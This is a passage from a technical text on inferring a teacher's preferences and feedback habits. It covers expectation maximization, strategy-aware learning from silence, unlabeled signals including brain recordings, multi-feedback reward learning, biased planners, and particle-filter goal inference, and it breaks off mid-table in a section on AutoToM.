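In the last three sections, the learner usually had the feedback mapping, except for one or two parameters. With a new teacher, it may have to infer the mapping and the teacher's wishes together, using its current estimate of each to improve its estimate of the other.

### Expectation maximization

Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described a general method for such problems in 1977, *expectation maximization* (EM). It holds one unknown fixed, updates the other, and repeats. Let u stand for what the teacher wants and Ω for the feedback mapping. The learner starts with a guess u₀ and alternates between two steps:

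1. Hold the guess about the wish fixed, and compute the probability of each mapping, P(Ω | D, uᵢ).
2. Hold those probabilities fixed, and choose the wish that best explains the data on average:

$$u_{i+1} = \arg\max_u \sum_{\Omega} P(\Omega \mid D, u_i)\,\ln P(D, \Omega \mid u)$$

Each round of EM either raises P(D | u), the probability of the data averaged over mappings, or leaves it unchanged. The guess therefore improves until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. EM also discards part of the posterior, because it keeps a distribution over mappings but only a single guess about the wish.

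### Two algorithms without experiments

Cederborg and Oudeyer outline two algorithms that apply this alternation to the joint problem. They present both as illustrations and report no experiments with either.

The simpler algorithm keeps a changing population of candidate utility functions and another of candidate mappings. After each new interaction, it does three things:

1. It discards candidates that predicted the new signal badly, or that have become nearly identical to others.
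2. It fills the gaps with new candidates that have a reasonable prior probability, fit the record so far, and lie away from the existing ones.
3. It adjusts the mappings to fit the current utility functions, then the utility functions to fit the current mappings, and repeats this several times.

The printed pseudocode mistakenly swaps the outputs of the third step, storing the adjusted mappings as utility functions and the utility functions as adjusted mappings.

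Unlike a single EM guess, a population can cover several peaks at once. But evaluating each population against a summary of the other loses information about which wish goes with which mapping, as the mean-field approximation did in the kitchen example.

The other algorithm allows one teacher to have several habits. Cederborg and Oudeyer call each habit a *generator*. Their examples include demonstrating again after a failed attempt, praising progress, pressing the punishment button when something breaks, cheering up a robot that looks sad, and glancing at an object the robot has mishandled. Each generator n has a tendency Gₙ to become active in a given situation and its own probabilities for the signals. The learner calculates how likely each generator is to have produced a signal f, a quantity that statisticians call its *responsibility*:

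$$r_n = \frac{G_n\,P(f \mid \Gamma_n, u)}{\sum_m G_m\,P(f \mid \Gamma_m, u)}$$

Suppose the kitchen robot believes that the teacher wants the cups on the shelf. It puts them in the cupboard and sees a plus, which has probability 0.1 under approval and 0.8 under encouragement. If the robot has just failed several times, so that encouragement has a tendency of 0.6 and approval 0.4, encouragement gets a responsibility of 0.48/0.52, or 92%, and the robot should treat the plus mostly as encouragement. If encouragement had a tendency of only 0.1, its responsibility would be 47%, and the plus would be a stronger reason to reconsider where the teacher wants the cups.

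The algorithm cycles through updates to the responsibilities, the utility function, how each generator behaves, and which situations activate it. These updates can change how it interprets earlier signals. A robot that hears "good robot" after a basketball lands near the hoop may first conclude that near misses are valuable. If it later learns that only a basket counts, it can reinterpret the comment as praise for coming closer than before.

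### Whether silence means approval

Many dog trainers give treats for good behavior and withhold them otherwise, so the dog can take silence to mean that it did something wrong. If a teacher only corrects mistakes, silence means that the learner did well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduces two algorithms that account for this difference, one of which infers the teacher's habit while it learns the task. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) adds the full derivation and larger studies of how people teach.

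#### The model

In their main task, a human teacher trains an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appears every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. Each point has one correct direction. The teacher can press a key to reward or punish the dog, or do nothing.

The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. If they think the action was correct, they reward it with probability 1 − μ⁺ and otherwise stay silent. If they think it was wrong, they punish it with probability 1 − μ⁻ and otherwise stay silent. The two numbers μ⁺ and μ⁻ describe the teacher's *strategy*. With ε = 0.05, the strategies give silence these meanings:

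| Strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Effect on the odds that the action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Divides them by 6.1 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | Multiplies them by 6.1 |

Under every strategy, a reward multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε = 19 and a punishment divides them by 19. The meaning of the two keys is therefore fixed from the start, and the learner has to infer only what silence means.

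#### The algorithms

Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) takes the strategy as given and applies Bayes' rule to the four directions for each rat position. Inferring SABL (I-SABL) treats μ⁺ and μ⁻ as unknown, with every pair of values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and uses EM. For each position, it picks the action with the highest score

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(n_a^{+} - n_a^{-}\bigr) + b\,n_a^{0}$$

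where n⁺, n⁻ and n⁰ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed action a in that position. The number b is the average logarithm of the factor by which silence changes the odds, weighted by how probable each strategy is under the current policy. A negative b means that silence counts against an action.

Suppose only the three strategies in the table are possible, and all are equally likely. With the rat on the left, the dog has run left twice and been rewarded both times, and has run up twice and received no response. With the rat at the top, the dog has run right once and received no response. I-SABL starts by guessing that "left" is correct when the rat is on the left and "right" is correct when it is at the top.

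1. Given this guess, the reward-focused strategy has a probability of 0.99, so b is −1.8.
2. For the rat on the left, "left" scores 2 × 2.9 = 5.9 and stays. For the rat at the top, "right" scores −1.8 and the other directions score 0, so the learner drops "right".

The next round slightly raises the probability of the reward-focused strategy but doesn't change the policy, so the algorithm stops. The dog has learned something about the second rat even though nobody ever responded to what it did there.

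#### Where EM commits too early

Under exact inference, silence provides no information about whether an action is correct until the teacher has given explicit feedback. A silent teacher might be reward-focused and displeased or punishment-focused and satisfied, and these are equally likely under a uniform prior. If the teacher is silent after the first action, the probability that the action is correct should therefore stay at 1/4.

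EM cannot represent that answer. If its starting policy includes the action the dog took, the silence makes a punishment-focused teacher look more likely, so b is positive and the learner keeps the action. With a different starting policy, b is negative and the learner rejects the action. I-SABL starts from a new random policy after every response, so its interpretation of the first silence depends on chance. A few explicit rewards or punishments remove the problem.

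Loftin and colleagues use EM because the number of possible policies grows exponentially. With twelve positions and four directions, there are 4¹², or about 17 million. But the learner can find the probability of each action without listing them, because the positions are independent once the strategy is fixed, as with the 100 chores in the earlier example. A 20 × 20 grid of values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ requires only about 400 × 12 × 4 = 19,200 terms and would give a nearly exact posterior to compare with EM. Loftin and colleagues measured how quickly the dog learned but did not make this comparison.

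#### Results with people

Loftin and colleagues ran two studies with volunteers, some of them recruited from dog-training communities. In the first, 71 of 126 users finished training at least one dog. SABL, which assumed a balanced strategy, learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated the feedback as a numerical reward to maximize. In the second study, 26 of 43 users finished at least one session. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

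I-SABL was not significantly faster than SABL at getting half or three quarters of the positions right. Its advantage appeared only in the time taken to reach a perfect policy. This fits the model, because a learner must already know the correct action for some positions before it can tell what silence means.

The second study may overstate how well I-SABL works, since nearly all its participants had experience with dog training, which made them more likely to be reward-focused. Strategies varied greatly between groups. Across both volunteer studies, 125 of 227 sessions were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, meaning that the teacher rarely responded at all. (The 2014 paper labels these figures as participants, but fewer people than that took part.) In three later studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, only 59 of 519 sessions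 were reward-focused and 446 were balanced. The agent's appearance, as a dog, robot, snake or arrow, made no significant difference. If a robot learned its prior over strategies from one group, that prior would fit the other group poorly.

Some teachers also changed strategy partway through. In the first volunteer study, 6.9% of sessions moved from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. One participant described rewarding every correct response early on and only a random selection later, so silence after a correct action became common. I-SABL assumes one strategy per session, so the same μ⁺ and μ⁻ would apply to both the early and late silences.

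#### What a wrong assumption does

Experiments with simulated teachers show how much the assumed strategy matters. In a 15 × 15 grid world, the learner had to find out which of 48 squares was the goal and whether to avoid each of two obstacle types, so there were 192 possible policies. With three strategies, there were 576 combinations of policy and strategy, and Loftin and colleagues updated the probabilities directly instead of using EM. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner ranked the right policy first.

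| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

A learner that ignores silence learns slowly from a teacher who is often silent, but it eventually succeeds. A learner that assumes the opposite of the teacher's strategy usually fails, because it takes the silence after its mistakes as approval. I-SABL avoids both problems with a modest number of extra steps. With a punishment-focused teacher, it needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the teacher mostly stayed silent when it acted correctly and it had learned to interpret that silence.

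These simulated teachers followed one of the three strategies exactly, and the learner knew their error rate. Volunteers had an estimated error rate of 8.5%. One participant also reported mistiming rewards and punishments at first, which can attach the feedback to the wrong action. The model does not account for timing errors.

### Signals without labels

Loftin's learner knows which key means reward. But when a teacher uses their own words, or brain activity is the only signal, the learner doesn't know at the start what the signals mean. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe an early system that knew some of a teacher's comments, such as "go right" or "bad robot", and learned the rest along with the task. Later systems started without any known comments and extended the approach to brain recordings. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013) studied the problem for robots in *Robot learning simultaneously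 a task and how to interpret human instructions*. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) addressed human feedback more generally in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, so that a person could start controlling a device without a calibration phase or an expert to define the signals.

*Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, Jonathan Grizou's 2014 thesis, assumes that the teacher has in mind one of a limited set of tasks. Each task implies which actions were correct and which were wrong, and therefore a label for each of the teacher's signals.

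#### Why the wrong task gives inconsistent labels

Take a robot that moves along a row of five cells. The teacher wants it in cell 1, 3 or 5. After every move, the teacher makes a sound, which the robot records as a single number, such as its pitch. The robot does not know which pitch means "correct".

| Move | Signal | Label if the goal is cell 1 | Label if the goal is cell 3 | Label if the goal is cell 5 |
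|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2.1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 2 to 3 | 1.8 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 3 to 4 | 7.2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 to 5 | 6.8 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 to 4 | 2.0 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

If the goal is cell 3, all the "correct" signals are close to 2 and all the "wrong" ones close to 7, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 within each group. If the goal is cell 5, the teacher must have used both low and high sounds for "correct", and the standard deviation within the groups is 2.26. Assuming the wrong goal gives the same label to signals with different meanings, so no simple rule connects labels to sounds. The robot can conclude that the goal is probably cell 3, and that a low sound means "correct".

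In Bayesian terms, the learner scores each task T by how well the signals fit its labels, averaged over possible meanings θ:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\int p(\theta)\,\prod_t p\bigl(f_t \mid \ell_T(s_t,a_t),\,\theta\bigr)\,d\theta$$

where ℓ_T(s, a) is the label that action a deserves in state s if T is the task, and θ describes how "correct" and "wrong" sound. The average over θ matters when data are scarce. A learner that instead used the best-fitting θ for each task would overrate a lucky grouping, because a few signals can form two tidy groups by chance. Enumerating a handful of tasks is easy, and with Gaussian signals and a conjugate prior the integral has a closed form, so this version of the problem does not even require EM.

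#### Tasks that no signal can tell apart

Cells 1 and 5 produce the same two groups in the table, with the names swapped, because every move toward one cell is a move away from the other. If the teacher had wanted cell 5, the robot could have explained all the sounds equally well by assuming that the goal was cell 1 and that it had the sounds' meanings backwards. Further moves would not help it tell the two goals apart. The contrary teacher in the kitchen example created the same problem. In general, two tasks are indistinguishable if one gives the opposite label to every available action and the learner considers the reversed meanings equally likely.

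The learner can tell the two tasks apart by taking an action that is right under both or wrong under both. Standing still in cell 2 is wrong whether the goal is cell 1 or cell 5. If the sound after standing still resembles the sounds after moves to the left, then moving left is wrong too, and the goal is cell 5. Knowing the meaning of one signal would also be enough.

The robot's choice of actions matters even without such symmetry. After the first two moves in the table, all three goals fit equally well, because each gives both signals the same label. The robot has to walk past cell 3 to learn more. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues also conclude that the machine must account for its uncertainty about the signals to plan its actions efficiently.

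#### A test with brain signals

Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues tested the approach with eight people in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (2015). An error-related potential is a change in brain activity after a person notices a mistake. A device moved over a grid toward a target that only the user knew, and the computer decoded the user's reactions to the device's moves. A brain-computer interface usually needs a calibration session first, with a known target so that the computer can label the recordings. Here the learner inferred the target and the decoder together, using a likelihood that tolerates noisy signals and a planner designed for large uncertainty about both.

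Iturrate and colleagues report that the device was usable from the start of the experiment without prior calibration. This is good evidence that the constraints of a task can replace labels even when the signals are noisy. Their comparison with standard calibration relied on simulations and earlier results, so it is weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost without labels. The task was also favorable because a grid has a short list of targets and clear labels for every move, both of which a household lacks. Later work has kept to similarly constrained problems. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) is a demonstration built around cracking a vault's code, and *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) deals with ranking and recovering mental targets.

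This kind of learner also depends on its assumptions about when people signal. If the teacher uses the low sound to encourage the robot after a mistake, the true task will also produce inconsistent labels, and a wrong task may fit better.

### Four kinds of feedback at once

Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning (MAVRL), a method from Baur and colleagues, instead assumes most of the mapping for each kind of feedback. It combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops in one approximate posterior over rewards. Its experiments are useful here mainly because some deliberately give the learner a wrong mapping.

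#### The four likelihoods

MAVRL uses the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons and the Boltzmann formula with Q-values for demonstrations. Each formula has its own β, which the programmer sets.

Ratings require *cutpoints*, the thresholds at which the teacher moves from one rating to the next. If a path has total reward R(ξ) and the ratings run from 1 to K, then

$$P(\text{rating } k \mid R) = \sigma\bigl(\psi_k - R(\xi)\bigr) - \sigma\bigl(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi)\bigr)$$

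where σ is the logistic function, ψ₁ to ψ_{K−1} are the cutpoints, ψ₀ is minus infinity and ψ_K is plus infinity. The cutpoints determine what a rating means. With three ratings and a path worth 1, a strict and a generous teacher respond like this:

| Teacher | Cutpoints | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 and 2 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Generous | −2 and 0 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

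A top rating from the strict teacher is therefore better evidence of a high reward. But adding the same constant to a path's reward and to every cutpoint does not change the probability of any rating. If the learner has to infer the cutpoints as well, ratings of paths of equal length cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, just as comparisons cannot.

For stops, MAVRL assumes that the teacher's patience runs out as mistakes accumulate. Let Δₖ be the Q-value lost at step k by not taking the best action. If the teacher has not yet intervened, they stop the robot at step t with probability

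$$h_t = 1 - \exp\left(-\kappa \sum_{k=1}^{t} \rho^{\,t-k}\,\Delta_k\right)$$

where κ measures how readily the teacher intervenes and ρ how slowly they forget earlier mistakes. Suppose κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and the robot loses nothing at the first step and 1 at each of the next two. The probability of a stop is then 0 at the first step, 0.63 at the second, and 0.78 at the third if the robot is still running. The teacher lets the whole path pass with a probability of only 0.08, so under this model the absence of a stop is strong evidence against those losses. Silence carries information here too, and its strength depends on a parameter that the learner may have wrong.

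#### What the learner fits

MAVRL extends AVRIL, the variational method from the previous section, and keeps its reward encoder and Q-network. Training maximizes

$$\sum_m E_q\bigl[\ln P(D_m \mid R, Q)\bigr] - w_1\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\bigr) + w_2\,L$$

where D_m is the feedback of type m and L is AVRIL's term for keeping rewards and Q-values consistent. Baur and colleagues list the rating cutpoints among the quantities that the method learns, although their pseudocode updates only the two networks. The β values and the stop parameters κ and ρ are fixed. They suggest that a future version could infer these as well.

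The sum in the objective replaces the hand-tuned weights that other methods use to balance different kinds of feedback. Once the noise parameters are known, the likelihoods determine how much one demonstration should count against, for example, 25 comparisons. A learner that overestimates β for demonstrations will therefore give them too much influence relative to the other feedback. The weights w₁ and w₂ still need tuning. In the tests with equal amounts of feedback, Baur and colleagues tuned them by the return under the true reward function, which nobody could measure with a real teacher.

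#### Speed and performance

All the feedback in the experiments was simulated. On the grid worlds, the learner usually received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 observations of stops and one demonstration. Returns are scaled so that 0 is random behavior and 100 is roughly the best possible.

MAVRL trained in 4.5 to 4.9 seconds on three grids, about 30 times faster than MCMC, which took 154 to 156 seconds. Its policies did as well as MCMC's or better. Baur and colleagues compared returns, not posteriors, so the result does not show that MAVRL's uncertainty estimates are accurate. AVRIL's were far too narrow in the previous section's tests.

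Joint inference clearly outperformed learning a separate reward function from each type of feedback and averaging the functions. On a grid with a cliff, MAVRL scored 100 and averaging scored 55. Using more types of feedback did not always improve the results. In the simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 116 and all four types together scored 94. When Baur and colleagues held the total at 64 pieces of feedback on a grid with traps, comparisons alone scored 75 and the mixture scored 46. But combinations matched or beat the best single type on the continuous control tasks, so the value of variety depends on how informative each type is in a given environment.

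#### When the learner has the mapping wrong

In the misspecification tests, Baur and colleagues changed how the simulated teacher behaved but kept the learner's assumptions the same. The changes were large. For comparisons, the teacher's β was 0.01, while the learner assumed 5. If one path's average reward per step is 1 point higher, this teacher picks that path 50.2% of the time, but the learner's model predicts 99.3%. The last two columns show the share of the original return that remained, first on the cliff grid and then on a grid with sparse rewards.

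| Corrupted feedback | Teacher's behavior | Learner's assumption | Return kept with that type alone | Return kept with all four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | β = 0.01 | β = 5 | 79%, 25% | 90%, 90% |
| Demonstrations | β = 0.1 | β = 10 | 19%, 10% | 38%, 50% |
| Ratings | Noise with standard deviation 2 | No added noise | 72%, 51% | 100%, 100% |
| Stops | Intervenes rarely | 20 times as ready to intervene | 35%, 22% | 100%, 90% |
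| All four | As above | As above | – | 43%, 50% |

Corrupting any one of comparisons, ratings or stops left the combined learner with at least 90% of its return, because the other three types of feedback outweighed the corrupted one. On two grids, corrupting only the demonstration did about as much damage as corrupting all four types. On a third grid, the learner kept 77% of its return when only the demonstration was corrupted and 56% when all four types were. Each figure averages only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points on the return scale, so the large drops are more reliable than the small differences.

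The assumed β helps explain why one demonstration could do so much harm. If two actions differ in Q-value by 0.5, a learner with β = 10 assigns the better one 148 times the probability of the other. The actual teacher was only 1.05 times as likely to choose it. The learner therefore treated a nearly random walk as a series of deliberate choices, and it had no second demonstration that might contradict the first. With 64 comparisons, by contrast, random errors can partly cancel out.

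A designer could reduce this risk by assuming a lower β for demonstrations, as Ghosal's results on overestimated rationality also suggest, or by inferring β from how well the demonstrations agree with the other feedback. Baur and colleagues tested neither approach. The corruptions they tested made the teacher noisier or less responsive but never reversed the meaning of a signal. A teacher who gives a struggling robot high ratings to encourage it errs consistently in one direction, so collecting more ratings from that teacher would reinforce the error.

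## Teachers with false beliefs and limited planning

Inferring a preference from an action requires an assumption about the person's beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a store shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

Suppose shoppers take the wrong can 5% of the time. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the choice raises the probability that Ben wants anchovies to 0.95. But if the learner knows that Ben hates anchovies and gave the wish for them a prior probability of only 0.01, the posterior is 0.16, and a misread label is the better explanation. A learner that never considers a misread label would have to conclude that Ben wants anchovies.

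### Temptation and closed restaurants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences, beliefs and a common planning bias together. They model the teacher with a *probabilistic program*, code that includes random choices, which takes the teacher's traits as input and outputs a probability for each action. An inference routine then uses observed actions to infer the traits that probably produced them.

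The program has five inputs:

- the utility of each outcome
- the teacher's initial beliefs about the world, which the teacher updates by Bayes' rule
- a noise parameter α, which plays the role of β
- a number k that says how strongly the teacher discounts the future
- the teacher's type: no discounting, "Naive" or "Sophisticated"

The discounting is *hyperbolic*, meaning that a reward delayed by d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the teacher prefers $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the teacher prefers to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, the same teacher takes the $100. A Naive teacher does not foresee such changes of mind, while a Sophisticated one does.

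Suppose a hungry teacher starts four steps from a Donut Store, with a Vegetarian Cafe two steps further along the same street. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, when the donuts bring regret. With k = 1, the values are:

| | Donut Store | Vegetarian Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival | 10 | 4 |
| Reward one step later | −6 | 8 |
| Total without discounting | 4 | 12 |
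| Discounted value at the start | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Discounted value one step from the Donut Store | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A Naive teacher sets out for the cafe but ends up eating donuts. A Sophisticated teacher knows that the short route leads to donuts, which are worth 1.0 when judged from the start. An eight-step detour to the cafe avoids the donut store and is worth 1.2, so this teacher takes the detour.

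In the version of the Naive path that Evans and colleagues use, a second branch of the Donut Store is closer to the start, so someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone there. Under the model, a learner can explain the path well in two ways. Either the teacher acts very randomly, or the teacher is Naive and values the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist the temptation.

A teacher's behavior has more possible explanations if the teacher can hold false beliefs. Suppose a teacher takes the long route to the cafe, and the learner knows that the Noodle Shop is closed. The teacher may be avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles and found the shop closed. The utility of noodles and the teacher's belief therefore depend on each other in the posterior. Noodles probably have a high utility if the teacher was confident that the shop was open, but otherwise the path provides no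 information about the utility of noodles.

#### Two trips for donuts, one to the cafe

In one case, the learner sees the teacher make three trips, eating twice at the Donut Store and once, after a long detour, at the Vegetarian Cafe. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the teacher prefers the cafe. A donut lover has no reason to take the detour, whereas someone who prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation might make all three trips. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

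Evans and colleagues report that the figure rises above 0.59 when their prior makes very noisy teachers less probable.

People also interpreted the same paths. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the teacher had accurate beliefs, and they had already seen two trips that suggested the teacher preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model scored highest, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both people's explanations and the model's scores. Temptation explains these paths only within a narrow range of utilities, which makes it a less probable explanation.

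For the three trips, 27 of 50 participants (54%) said that the teacher preferred the cafe, which is close to the model's 0.59. The paper gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, but that is one standard error for a sample of 50. The correct 95% interval is about twice as wide and includes an even split. The result is good evidence that people do not just count choices, but weak evidence that 0.59 is the right number, especially since the share of people who hold an opinion is not a degree of confidence. Evans and colleagues name better standards than human judgment as a priority for future work.

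#### Why enumeration stops scaling

Evans and colleagues compute the posterior by replacing each continuous trait with a grid of values and enumerating every combination, using dynamic programming to reuse intermediate results. The only approximation comes from the spacing of the grid, so the posterior keeps every dependence among preferences, beliefs and biases.

But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits, as it did for the teacher with twenty parameters. Here there are ten traits: two rewards for each of three restaurants, a belief about whether each of two shops is open, k and α. With ten levels for each, the three types of teacher give about 21 billion combinations. At a millisecond per combination, the calculation would take eight months.

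A millisecond is also an optimistic estimate for all but very small worlds, because a teacher who is unsure about the world has to plan for how their beliefs will change as they act.

### Following plans as they unfold

Most methods for inferring goals compute the best plan for every possible goal and measure how far the teacher departed from it. A teacher who cannot find the best plan may get stuck, turn back or fail. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead model a teacher who plans a few steps ahead, carries out the partial plan, and plans again.

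Their simulated teacher searches for a route with A*, a standard search method that explores promising states first, with some randomness added. A randomly drawn budget limits how many states the teacher explores. When the budget runs out, the teacher heads for a promising state found so far. The learner's posterior for a goal g after observations o₁ to o_t is then

$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{p} P(p \mid g)\, P(o_{1:t} \mid p)$$

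where p runs over all the sequences of partial plans that the teacher might have made. There are far too many to list.

#### The particle filter

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, approximates this sum with a *particle filter*. Each particle is one complete story about the teacher, consisting of a goal and the plans made so far. The learner proceeds as follows:

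1. Draw a set of particles with goals from the prior, and give them equal weights.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan covers this step. If not, simulate some more planning for it.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability that its plan gives to the observation.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, *resample*: draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that good stories multiply and bad ones disappear.
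5. After resampling, propose a new goal or a revised plan for each particle, and accept or reject it with the Metropolis-Hastings rule. This step is called *rejuvenation*.

Suppose a teacher in a maze wants a red, yellow or blue gem, and the learner has six particles. The teacher moves up and then left. Under each particle, an observed position has a likelihood of 0.9 if the particle predicted it and 0.1 otherwise.

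| Goal | Planned moves | Weight after two moves | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Right, right | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Red | Up, right | 0.09 | 4.9% |
| Yellow | Up, left | 0.81 | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Up, up | 0.09 | 4.9% |
| Blue | Up, left | 0.81 | 44.5% |
| Blue | Right, up | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The red gem now has a probability of 5%, yellow 49% and blue 45%. The effective sample size has dropped from 6 to 2.5, so the learner resamples. With six draws, there is a 71% chance that no red particle survives, in which case the estimated probability of red becomes zero. If the teacher later turns toward the red gem, ordinary weighting cannot restore the hypothesis, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Rejuvenation can restore it by proposing goals close to the teacher's current position.

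The filter saves most of its time in the second step. The learner doesn't replan for a particle whose plan still covers the next move, and it never plans for parts of the world that no particle has reached.

#### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher and plans for every goal in advance. They also tested a second version of that method, with the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which states the teacher would visit. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

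| Test world | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with the path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words, 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In Taxi, which has only 125 states, planning in advance was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the three larger worlds, SIPS did far better than the standard method, whose planner mostly failed to converge. The standard method did no better than chance in two of those worlds. By this stage, the version with advance knowledge ranked the right goal first more often than SIPS in all four worlds. But SIPS was more confident earlier. Halfway through Block Words, it gave the true goal an average probability of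 0.83, compared with 0.29 for the version with advance knowledge.

These results come from experiments with only ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation. The suboptimal test paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with matching parameters, which favors SIPS. The comparison also changes the model of the teacher and the approximation at the same time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not compare the particles with the exact posterior of their own model, so the approximation error is unknown.

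Some tests used teachers that did not match the model. On paths made by five people, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% of the time in Block Words. Its accuracy in Block Words fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated teacher used a much cruder guide to which states were promising.

The advantage of modeling limited planning is clearest when a teacher fails. In one maze, the teacher wastes a key on the first door toward the blue gem and then cannot open the second. SIPS still infers that the teacher wanted the blue gem, because someone who plans only a few steps ahead could easily make this mistake. Across ten paths, SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann-rational model with advance knowledge.

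#### Adding instructions

Some of the same researchers extended this approach to language in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024). Their method, CLIPS, models a person who plans for both themselves and the assistant, then mentions some of the planned actions in an instruction. A language model estimates how likely a person is to express a given command in the observed words.

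For example, a person might walk toward a door and ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys. For each possible goal, the learner works out which red key a joint plan would need, and combines this with evidence from the person's movements. It must not treat its own actions as evidence in the same way. Otherwise, a learner that had been standing still would conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

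On 30 problems with doors, keys and gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, and people gave it 0.67. CLIPS gave it 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the actions. On 25 problems in a simulated household, CLIPS gave the true goal 0.63 with both sources, 0.37 with only the instruction and 0.25 with only the actions. Its goal probabilities also correlated at 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 participants. CLIPS outperformed GPT-4V, an early model that handles images, but this is weak evidence about how it compares with newer models.

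CLIPS went back to enumeration because its test problems had at most twelve goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that enumeration does not scale to many goals, plans and commands, and suggest using particle filters instead. But a particle filter still requires a set of candidate goals, and people's goals do not come from a fixed list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes goals based on the teacher's actions so far. In Block Words, when the letter "i" sits on top of "n", the algorithm proposes "pink" as the word the teacher may be spelling. A particle filter then weighs the proposal.

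### Hypotheses from a language model

A language model can also propose the hypotheses, and estimate how well each one explains the behavior. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use one for every part of the calculation:

1. The language model extracts the facts, actions and statements from a story, and decides which mental states matter for the question.
2. It proposes a few possible values for each one, such as "she believes the roses are fresh".
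3. It estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs, for example how likely a person with this belief and goal is to act as she did. Very unlikely hypotheses drop out.
4. Ordinary code multiplies these numbers and sums over the mental states that the question does not ask about.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the algorithm adds another mental state or an earlier event and repeats the calculation.

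In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and then a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. The algorithm then adds her actions and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal is unlikely to use roses that she believes are damaged.

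Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about what people believe and want, with GPT-4o as the language model.

| Question set | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with hand-built models |
|---|---|---|---|
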